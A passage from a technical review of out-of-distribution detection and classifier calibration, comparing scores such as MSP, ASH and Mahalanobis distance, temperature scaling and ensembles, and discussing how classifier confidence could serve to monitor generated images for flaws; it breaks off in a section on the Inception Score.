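Hundreds of papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs followed, but they used different test sets, and some tuned their methods on the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to compare about 40 methods under the same rules. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR categories, and set aside pictures for tuning. For classifiers trained on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD pictures come from two collections. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked pictures. The far-OOD pictures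 show plants, surface textures and various other objects.

The table compares MSP with two alternatives. ASH alters the network's internal activations before computing a score, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of the nearest class. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC and then the far-OOD AUROC:

| Training data (network) | MSP | ASH | Mahalanobis distance |
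|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 88.0 / 90.7 | 75.3 / 78.5 | 84.2 / 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | 80.3 / 77.8 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 58.7 / 69.4 |
| ImageNet-200 (ResNet-18) | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 61.9 / 74.7 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | 76.0 / 85.2 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |

An AUROC of 76% is well above chance but too low for a good alarm. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding error rates for MSP on the ImageNet-1K classifier. With the threshold set to catch 95% of near-OOD images, MSP also flags 66% of normal images. At the same detection rate for far-OOD images, it flags 51% of normal images.

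MSP usually detects far unfamiliar pictures better than near ones, but on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse on the far ones. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar pictures by content, so "far" describes how different they look to a person. A classifier won't necessarily have low confidence on pictures that look very different. Hein and colleagues' smoothed noise, for example, got higher confidence than real photographs.

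No method was best on every benchmark. ASH had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 it scored more than 12 points below MSP. Mahalanobis distance scored close to MSP on CIFAR-10, but was near chance on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images.

Some methods in the benchmark also train on examples of unfamiliar pictures. One of them, outlier exposure, raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the similarity between the unfamiliar training pictures and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. A flaw detector would probably also do best on flaws like those in its training examples.

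### A different network changes the ranking

The ImageNet-1K results above come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Yahiaoui and colleagues also report results under OpenOOD's rules for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which use attention layers. Each cell again gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
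| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 / 74.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 | 75.2 / 91.5 |

ASH is the best of the three scores on ResNet-50 but worse than guessing on Swin-T, where it tends to rate unfamiliar pictures as more normal than familiar ones. On far-OOD pictures, Mahalanobis distance goes from last on ResNet-50 to first on Swin-T. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of these methods do badly on transformers because researchers designed them for convolutional networks. Anyone picking a score from a published ranking therefore needs to check which network the ranking is based on.

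MSP is rarely the best score, but its results vary by only about three points across the three networks. It also doesn't benefit much from a more accurate classifier. Swin-T classifies 81.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly and ResNet-50 only 76.2%, yet MSP's near-OOD AUROC differs by less than a point between them.

Broader training seems to help more. Zhang and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size, an ordinary ImageNet classifier and one built on DINOv2, which learned its features from a very large number of unlabelled images. The DINOv2 version was better at detecting unfamiliar pictures in every comparison, and also better at classification. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD pictures but had mixed results on near-OOD ones.

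Newer scores also do better than MSP. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a method that records the range of values each feature takes in groups of similar training images, then counts how many features of a new image fall outside those ranges. One version scored 83.0% on near-OOD and 93.0% on far-OOD inputs with Swin-T, compared with 78.6% and 95.1% with ResNet-50. The near-OOD result with Swin-T is the highest in their comparison, but a monitor would need a much higher score to catch nearly everything without many false alarms.

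### Narrow training data

ImageNet includes animals, vehicles, tools and food, but many working classifiers are used on only one kind of picture. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained classifiers on eight single-subject collections, including tissue slides, satellite images, clothing, rocks and yoga poses. They left about a third of the categories in each collection out of training, then tested the classifiers on pictures from those missing categories and on pictures from outside the collection, such as house numbers or chest X-rays.

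With ResNet-50, MSP's average AUROC was 81.0% on pictures from elsewhere and 73.0% on the missing categories. Mahalanobis distance reached 91.2% on pictures from elsewhere, but only 72.4% on the missing categories. An MSP alarm set to catch 95% of the pictures from elsewhere also flagged 51% of normal ones, which is a high false-alarm rate when the difference can be as obvious as that between a tissue slide and a house number.

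The explanation is similar to Li and colleagues' cat-dog example. Every picture in a collection of tissue slides looks like a tissue slide, so that trait doesn't help distinguish one tissue type from another, and training doesn't teach the network to represent it. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, but for colon tissue slides they effectively varied in only about five directions, slightly fewer than the six training categories. A picture of something else is represented in the same few directions, so it can easily land near a familiar class.

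DINOv2's features had the opposite problem. Mahalanobis distance computed on them reached 99.6% on pictures from elsewhere but only 62.3% on the missing categories. DINOv2 captures how a tissue slide differs from a satellite image, but it had not learned to tell tissue types apart. The researchers therefore trained ResNet-50 on its usual task and also to predict the parts of DINOv2's features that do not depend on the category. This raised MSP's AUROC from 81.0% to 84.3% on pictures from elsewhere and from 73.0% to 76.6% on the missing categories.

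If a company uses a classifier trained on product photographs to check generated ones, a flawed output will usually still look like a product photograph. The results on missing categories are therefore more relevant, and every score performed poorly on them.

Shah (2026) gives a more extreme case in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases, which it did with about 93% accuracy. MSP's AUROC was 77.5% on textures, but 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers. The figure for flowers means that, more often than not, the classifier was more confident about a flower than about an apple leaf. Shah's text gives 58% for flowers, which is roughly what 41.5% becomes if the score is reversed, but confidence would be nearly useless as an anomaly signal either way.

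Two changes to the classifier improved detection a lot. Shah replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once because they do not have to add up to 100%. This raised AUROC to 75.1% on cars and 79.4% on flowers, still without any unfamiliar pictures in the training data. Adding a sixth category for "none of these", trained on 1,600 assorted photographs, raised AUROC to at least 99.9% on all three test sets. Shah treats this as an upper bound, since it requires labelled examples in advance. The study is small and covers only one network, but it suggests that a classifier's design can matter more than which score a monitor reads from it.

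### Faults in the tests

A poor AUROC can also come from a badly built test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 32.6%. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar category, but they were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference examples of normal documents. The detector correctly rated memos as normal, and the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

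Balachandran turned this into a check for other benchmarks. A simple classifier learns from labeled examples to separate the normal items from the supposedly unfamiliar ones. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector without labels does badly, the unfamiliar items may have been in the training data. In 52 trial settings, the check found 18 of 20 planted errors and raised one false alarm. Balachandran then ran it on 24 common pairings of training and test data. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, probably because the two collections are similar. The standard pairings therefore seem free of this mistake.

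According to Balachandran, *In or Out?* found that in some widely used ImageNet test sets, more than half of the "unfamiliar" images showed objects from the classifier's own categories. A classifier is right to be confident on such images, but the test counts them as missed anomalies. NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, came out of the effort to fix this.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, went further and tried to build a test in which only the category changes. They took pictures from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the unfamiliar pictures would look similar to the familiar ones. They removed every category that was broader or narrower than a familiar one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet-1K category "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because their categories overlap in ways the labels do not record.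 They then spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out pairs such as violas and violins. Checking individual pictures took another six hours. The final set has 31,807 pictures in 637 categories.

They tested nine scores on 13 networks and found that the newer ones improved very little on MSP. ASH was among the nine, so its large lead on OpenOOD's far-OOD pictures may partly reflect differences in how the pictures look, not only in what they show. MSP didn't do well either. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same pictures, even the best of the networks described earlier failed to flag more than half of them. ImageNet-OOD is also limited because it contains no unfamiliar animals or plants, which might be among the hardest cases for a classifier trained on so many.

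### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a score detects pictures from categories the classifier was not trained on. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that this is often the wrong test, because the stated goal is usually to stop classifiers from failing silently. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears receives a picture of a kind of ape that was not in its training data. If it correctly answers "ape", there is no failure to detect. The classifier does fail if it mistakes a familiar kind of bear for an ape, but the usual test still gives the score credit for treating that picture as normal.

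Jaeger and colleagues instead test failure prediction, or ranking a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones. AUROC can mislead if a method also changes the classifier, because a worse classifier may make more errors that are easy to spot. They therefore use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among answers that pass a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

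Suppose a classifier gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong. Accepting one, two, three or four answers, starting with the most confident, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the average would be 0.06. A more accurate classifier also lowers the average.

The study compared scores from four research areas that had rarely been tested against one another. The test images included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, images damaged in 15 ways at five strengths, and images from categories left out of training. Plain MSP was the best method overall, so it can still be a reasonable choice for some purposes despite its weaker results on OpenOOD.

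Xia and Bouganis explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* how a score can get better at detecting unfamiliar pictures but worse at catching wrong answers. This can happen because the usual test for detecting unfamiliar pictures counts both right and wrong answers as normal. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.7, a wrong answer scores 0.4 and an unfamiliar picture scores 0.5. The unfamiliar picture scores below two of the three normal ones, so AUROC is 67%. If a new score changes only the wrong answer, from 0.4 to 0.8, the unfamiliar picture scores below all three and AUROC rises to 100%, although the picture is no easier to tell from a right answer than before. The wrong answer now scores above one of the right ones, so the AUROC for separating wrong from right answers falls from 100% to 50%.

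Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in real classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet categories, where it got 19% of its answers wrong, and compared the right answers separately with the wrong ones and with unfamiliar pictures from nine sources:

| Score | AUROC, wrong against right answers | AUROC, unfamiliar pictures against right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% |
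| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 90.1% | 93.4% |

ViM combines energy with a residual, which measures how much of a picture's features lies outside the directions common in training. Energy and ViM are both about a point better than MSP at detecting unfamiliar pictures, but eight to ten points worse at detecting wrong answers. With a threshold that passes 95% of right answers, MSP also passes 52% of wrong answers, energy 70% and ViM 78%.

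On plant photographs from iNaturalist, energy beat MSP in the usual test. But when the photographs were compared only with inputs the classifier got right, the two scores were almost tied, at 94.1% and 94.2%. Energy's advantage came from giving higher scores to inputs the classifier got wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reach the same conclusion about the newer scores they tested on ImageNet.

Xia and Bouganis's own method, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), tries to avoid the trade. It starts from a softmax score *S*₁, such as MSP, and uses a second score *S*₂ from the features only when that score is unusually low:

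*C* = −(*S*₁ᵐᵃˣ − *S*₁) (1 + exp(−*b*(*S*₂ − *a*)))

*S*₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of *S*₁, which is 1 for MSP. The constant *a* is three standard deviations below the average *S*₂ of normal pictures, and *b* is one divided by that standard deviation. For a picture with an MSP of 0.90 and an average *S*₂, the exponential is only 0.05 and has almost no effect. If its *S*₂ is three standard deviations below average, the exponential is 1 and the picture ranks like one with an average *S*₂ and an MSP of 0.81. At four standard deviations below, the equivalent MSP is 0.65.

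Combining the scores this way keeps nearly all of the ability to catch wrong answers and adds up to two points on unfamiliar pictures. It also limits the damage from a bad second score. On colonoscopy images, the residual did worse than guessing, but combining it with MSP lowered the AUROC only from 95.8% to 95.5%. The best score still depends on the inputs a monitor is likely to receive. MSP did best when wrong answers were the main problem, while the alternatives caught up as unfamiliar pictures became more common or more harmful.

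### What counts as normal

Monitoring generated images is a different task from both of these tests. Failure prediction measures how well confidence identifies the classifier's own errors, while a monitor has to detect the generator's errors. A classifier that labels a six-fingered hand "hand" is correct, so high confidence improves its score on the test. MSP's good results at failure prediction therefore suggest that it could catch malformed outputs mainly when the damage is severe enough to make the classifier mislabel the image.

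The tests of unfamiliar categories have a similar limitation, which is clearest in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting. Here Zhang and colleagues add damaged pictures (including blurred ones), pictures in a different style, and new photographs of the old categories to the normal group. Flagging a blurred dog therefore counts as a false alarm. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, adding these pictures lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD pictures.

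Zhang and colleagues treat this drop as a weakness that future methods should fix. For an output monitor, it might be partly useful, because it suggests that MSP falls on many altered pictures, and a monitor meant to catch blurred outputs should flag a blurred picture of a dog. The lower confidence is also often justified, since the classifier's accuracy on the enlarged normal group was only 54%.

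But the same figures also cover pictures that are unusual only in style. A user who asks for a painting of a dog should get something unlike a photograph, but an alarm that reacts to style would flag it. The combined AUROC doesn't separate the drop due to damage from the drop due to style.

Other scores may be even more prone to these false alarms than MSP. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a set of familiar categories in different styles, using groups of pictures at similar distances from the training data. The newer scores were more sensitive to a change of style than to a new category, and MSP showed less of this bias. For example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer but lowered the picture's ranking by nearly 40 percentage points on two of the newer scores.

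Zhang and colleagues also excluded two older test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, from OpenOOD because their obvious artifacts made detection trivial. This makes sense in a test of unfamiliar categories, since a method could score well by reacting to the artifacts and ignoring the content. But visible artifacts in generated images are among the flaws a monitor should detect, so the benchmark's results may understate how well the tested methods detect crude damage.

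These benchmarks are more likely to overstate than understate how well classifier confidence detects small flaws. Jaeger and colleagues object to the name "near-OOD" because many covariate shifts are nearer to the training data than any new category is. For example, a realistic hand with a sixth finger has the right category, texture and lighting, and differs from a normal hand in one small area. MSP scored 76% on near-OOD pictures, but those pictures showed entirely different things, so there is little reason to expect it to do as well on the hand.

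## Whether stated confidence stays accurate when the data change

AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked, but an alarm with a fixed threshold also depends on their values. If answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right 60% of the time this month and 30% next month, a threshold chosen this month will be wrong for next month's data.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

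P(the answer is right | confidence is *p*) = *p*

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9. If 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident, with a gap of 0.2. If 97 are right, it is underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps into one number. It sorts *n* answers into groups of similar confidence, measures the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

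ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If the same classifier gives another 300 answers at 0.6 confidence and 180 of them are right, that group has no gap. ECE over all 400 answers is then (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0) / 400, or 0.05.

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate image classifiers of the time were often badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the much older and less accurate LeNet. They attribute this to the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to the right answer. Once the network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Late in one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

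### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommend is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number *T*, the temperature. It works in four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and store the logits.
3. For different values of *T*, compute softmax(*z* / *T*) and average the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.
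4. Keep the *T* with the lowest average and use it for all later inputs.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With *T* = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's answer and its accuracy don't change.

This simple correction reduced ECE on new examples from the same source from 16.5% to 1.3% for the CIFAR-100 network, from 5.5% to 1.9% for an ImageNet classifier, and from 6.6% to 1.8% for a classifier of film reviews. A more flexible method, which fits a table of weights to the logits, raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of held-out examples.

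The held-out examples must include at least one that the classifier gets wrong. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the search then has a single best temperature. If the classifier gets every example right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every answer. This could easily happen to a flaw detector calibrated on a few dozen obvious flaws. One precaution they mention is to keep *T* at 1 or above.

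Language model users may know temperature as the setting that controls how varied the generated text is. That setting also divides the logits, but people choose its value by hand instead of fitting it to labelled answers.

### Good calibration is not good detection

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. For any fixed temperature *T*, a larger gap means higher confidence, so changing *T* doesn't change the order of the inputs or the AUROC. Rescaling therefore can't make the scores better at separating a new kind of flaw from sound outputs.

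With three or more classes, the order can shift slightly, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability divides among the other classes:

| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| (1.2, 0, −10) | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The first input has two competing classes that gain probability as the temperature rises, while the second has only one. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including ODIN, use temperature because of this effect. But temperature scaling for calibration picks the value that best fits the labelled answers, and that value may not improve detection.

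A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones. Suppose nine in ten outputs are sound, and a flaw detector gives every output a 0.9 probability of being sound. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but flawed and sound outputs get the same score. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about any classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies.

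*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) provides a milder example. Its CIFAR-10 classifier uses only the ordinary training loss, followed by temperature scaling. It reached an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the other methods tested, but its AUROC on unfamiliar inputs was only 80.2%. Plain MSP did better on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD. The comparison is rough because the networks and test images differ, but it shows that an excellent ECE doesn't guarantee excellent detection.

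### Inputs with no right answer

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so it requires a right answer. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no right answer for a picture of an airplane. If both possible answers counted as errors, confidence would have to be 0 to match accuracy, but with two classes it can't fall below 0.5. Ovadia and colleagues look at how confidence and entropy vary on such inputs instead of computing ECE.

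A hand detector should label a six-fingered hand "hand", so it can be perfectly calibrated on such hands and still miss the flaw. A flaw detector is instead judged on whether it labels the hand "flawed", so its calibration is defined even on very strange outputs, provided people can agree on which outputs are flawed.

### How calibration decays as pictures get worse

The 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues was the first large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated when the data change. For images, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, made by applying 16 types of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They fitted the temperature on undamaged images only, as a developer would have to do before knowing how the data would change.

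Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whichever method they used. At mild levels, the methods all had similarly low ECE. At stronger levels, temperature scaling lost much of its benefit, and ensembles did better. Their ensembles averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. In the table, the upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the damaged versions exceeded:

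| ECE over the damaged versions | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still worked better than no correction on images. But it made calibration worse for predicting clicks on online advertisements, where the researchers simulated changes in the data by randomly replacing some of the input categories. Median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 without scaling and 0.113 with it. The ensemble, at 0.100, did no better than the ordinary network without scaling.

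The researchers also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts about ten others. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, while temperature scaling hardly raised it. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones, even the ensemble, the best method, was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. An ensemble of ten networks also takes ten times the computation of one, although they found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

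### Newer image classifiers

By 2021, the best image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 classifiers on ImageNet and many altered versions of it. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolutions nor attention, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration got worse on damaged pictures, but more slowly than that of the other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean pictures but better calibrated on damaged ones. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also reports a lower calibration error for a vision transformer than for a ResNet at every brightness level from 50% darker to 50% brighter.

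Minderer and colleagues warn that ECE is sensitive to how it is calculated. In one family of ResNets, more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated depending on how many groups the researchers sorted the answers into. Small differences in ECE between two classifiers may therefore mean little, especially if the two values come from different papers.

They also show that a classifier can seem to become better calibrated as pictures get worse. They worked out the best temperature for each dataset. Most classifiers needed a temperature slightly above 1 on clean pictures and a higher one on damaged pictures, which means they became more overconfident. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, started out underconfident. Damage lowered its accuracy towards its stated confidence, so its ECE fell. After the researchers corrected the underconfidence on clean pictures, its ECE rose with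 damage, as it did for the other classifiers.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the same pattern in three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On clean ImageNet pictures, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its stated confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. As the researchers damaged the pictures more, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones.

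Temperature scaling then helped on clean pictures and could backfire on damaged ones. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two strongest levels of damage, it made EVA's ECE worse by 0.018 and 0.034 than with no correction. These made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Confidence before scaling | 0.80 | 0.70 |
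| Confidence after scaling | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Before scaling, the classifier's confidence is lower than its accuracy on clean pictures and happens to match its accuracy on damaged ones. Scaling removes the gap on clean pictures but creates a gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy on damaged ones.

Hekler and colleagues describe the newer networks as more robust. Minderer and colleagues' analysis suggests instead that the networks' initial underconfidence merely offsets the usual drift towards overconfidence at one particular level of damage. Both explanations could be partly true, because Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence moved less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones. However, the advantage didn't carry over when they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify photographs of skin lesions. ECE again rose as damage made the classifiers less accurate.

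#### Satellite pictures

Recent work still often finds overconfidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze the features of 16 image networks, most of them pretrained on satellite or everyday pictures, and trained a new last layer for each of four satellite-image tasks. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was mostly below 0.04. With clouds at the middle level, accuracy fell to 34%, and ECE was above 0.2 for all but one network. With clouds at the highest level, accuracy was 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur did much less harm.

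ECE on clean images also did not predict which network would do best under clouds. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07 at the middle level, where 1 would mean the same order. Minderer and colleagues had found that the best-calibrated families on ImageNet largely stayed the best on altered pictures, so whether clean-image ECE predicts the ranking may depend on the type of image or damage.

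Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell more for the images whose features had moved furthest from their clean versions, which is close to what an anomaly alarm needs. Confidence hardly reacted, with a correlation of about −0.17 for networks pretrained on everyday pictures and −0.07 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. Wrong answers with both a large feature movement and a confidence above 0.9 made up 14% of test images for the satellite and aerial group, compared with 6% for the everyday group. The researchers suspect that pretraining on satellite images teaches networks to ignore disturbances such as clouds, which would keep confidence steady even as the answers get worse, but their evidence is only correlational.

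Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies, and none solved the problem. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for the damage. A Gaussian-process layer, which averages over many possible last layers, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The ensemble result is consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' good results with ensembles, because Lehmann and colleagues combined five last layers that all read the same frozen features, and such an ensemble has less variety than ten separate networks.

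### Language models and detectors trained on anomalies

Further training can upset a language model's calibration even when the inputs stay the same. According to a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, cited by Mattei and Loureiro, language models are generally fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both at predicting the next piece of text and at answering questions. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can then damage this calibration. If a monitor uses a language model as its classifier, updating that model could therefore change what the monitor's scores mean.

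A classifier trained on labelled anomalies can have a very low ECE and still be highly confident in its wrong answers. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) studied classifiers that label computer logs, which are records of a machine's activity, as normal or anomalous. These classifiers resemble flaw detectors, although the logs are not generated text. In one experiment, small networks had accuracy above 99.9% and a tiny ECE, but their average confidence in their wrong answers was at least 0.90 and rose to nearly 0.99 in the largest network.

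Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 logs, gives every answer a confidence of 0.999, and gets ten wrong. Its accuracy is 0.999, so its ECE is zero. But if those ten errors are all missed anomalies, they have the same confidence score as the correct answers, so the scores can't be used to find them. Rare flaws have so little weight in the average that a monitor's overall ECE barely reflects them. Measuring confidence separately on the flawed outputs that the detector missed is more informative.

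Li, Wang and Lu tested whether standard corrections lower confidence in wrong answers. The table shows the average confidence in those answers for three of their combinations of log collection and detector:

| Logs and detector | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL, NeuralLog | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.509 |
| Spirit, GPT-2 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.500 |
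| Liberty, NeuralLog | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.683 |

The paper's own method, LoRD (Log Reconstruction and Distance), learns what the detector's features usually look like when an answer is right, separately for "normal" and "anomalous" answers. If the features behind a new answer look unusual, LoRD moves the confidence towards 0.5. Any method could get a low number in this table by making every answer uncertain, so the result matters only because confidence in correctly detected anomalies stayed high. LoRD can lower confidence selectively because it uses the features, which contain information that temperature scaling does not use.

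### Moved scores and lost separation

When a monitor's scores stop working after a change in the data, either of two things may have happened. All the scores may have moved together, or flawed and sound outputs may have started to get the same scores. Take a flaw detector that reports the probability of "flawed" and raises an alarm above 0.5. Here are two sound and two flawed outputs from an old image generator, and from two possible new ones:

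| | Sound outputs | Flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.95 |
| New generator A | 0.0003, 0.0009 | 0.12, 0.27 |
| New generator B | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.88 |

With generator A, the detector misses both flawed outputs because their scores have shifted below the threshold. They still score far above the sound outputs, so AUROC is still 100%. With a few fresh labels, a developer can fix this by recalibrating or lowering the threshold.

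Temperature scaling cannot correct this error. A two-class detector's result can be written as one number *s*, the logit for "flawed" minus the logit for "sound". With generator A, *s* is 4 lower for every output, so the flawed outputs now have values of −2 and −1. Temperature scaling divides *s* by a positive number *T*, which leaves negative values negative, so no temperature can raise these outputs' probability of being flawed above 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues also describe, multiplies *s* by one fitted number and adds another. Multiplying by 1 and adding 4 restores the original probabilities exactly.

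With generator B, each score is as common among sound outputs as among flawed ones, so AUROC is 50%. Half the outputs scored 0.12 are flawed, as are half of those scored 0.88. Correct recalibration on fresh labels would therefore change every score to 0.5, which would reduce ECE to zero but leave the detector unable to distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones. To do that, the monitor needs different information, either from the detector's features or from a new detector trained on generator B's flaws.

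Most real changes probably mix the two. Separation can also seem lost when it isn't, if images from different generators are pooled. When generator A's images and the old generator's arrive in the same stream, A's flawed images score 0.12 and 0.27 and the old generator's sound ones score at most 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 still works. But if A had lowered *s* by 7 instead of 4, its flawed images would score about 0.007 and 0.02, no higher than the old generator's sound ones. No single threshold would then work for the mixed stream, although recalibrating each generator's scores separately would still separate every flawed image from every sound one.

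## Tests on generated images

Researchers have used classifiers to grade image generators for about ten years, which has produced direct evidence on whether confidence falls when a generated image is flawed. Most of this evidence comes from averages over many images, but a monitor has to score each image separately. Malformed hands are the best-studied flaw.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human raters. GANs (generative adversarial networks) are image generators that learn by competing against a second network, which tries to tell their pictures from real ones. The researchers ran every generated picture through Inception, an ImageNet classifier. They reasoned that a picture of a meaningful object should get a low-entropy answer, with most of the probability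 on a few categories. A good generator should also produce varied pictures, so the average of all the answers should have high entropy. The score combines the two:

IS = exp( average over *x* of KL( p(*y*|*x*) ‖ p(*y*) ) )

Here p(*y*|*x*) is the classifier's list of probabilities for picture *x*, and p(*y*) is the average of those lists over all the pictures. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(*y*|*x*) ln [p(*y*|*x*) / p(*y*)], which measures how far one list is from the other. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score is a difference between two entropies:

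ln IS = H(*y*) − H(*y*|*x*)

H(*y*) is the entropy of the average answer, and H(*y*|*x*) is the average entropy of the answers to single pictures. With 1,000 categories, the score must lie between 1 and 1,000. With only two categories, cat and dog, it lies between 1 and 2:

| Generator's pictures | H(*y*) | H(*y*\|*x*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
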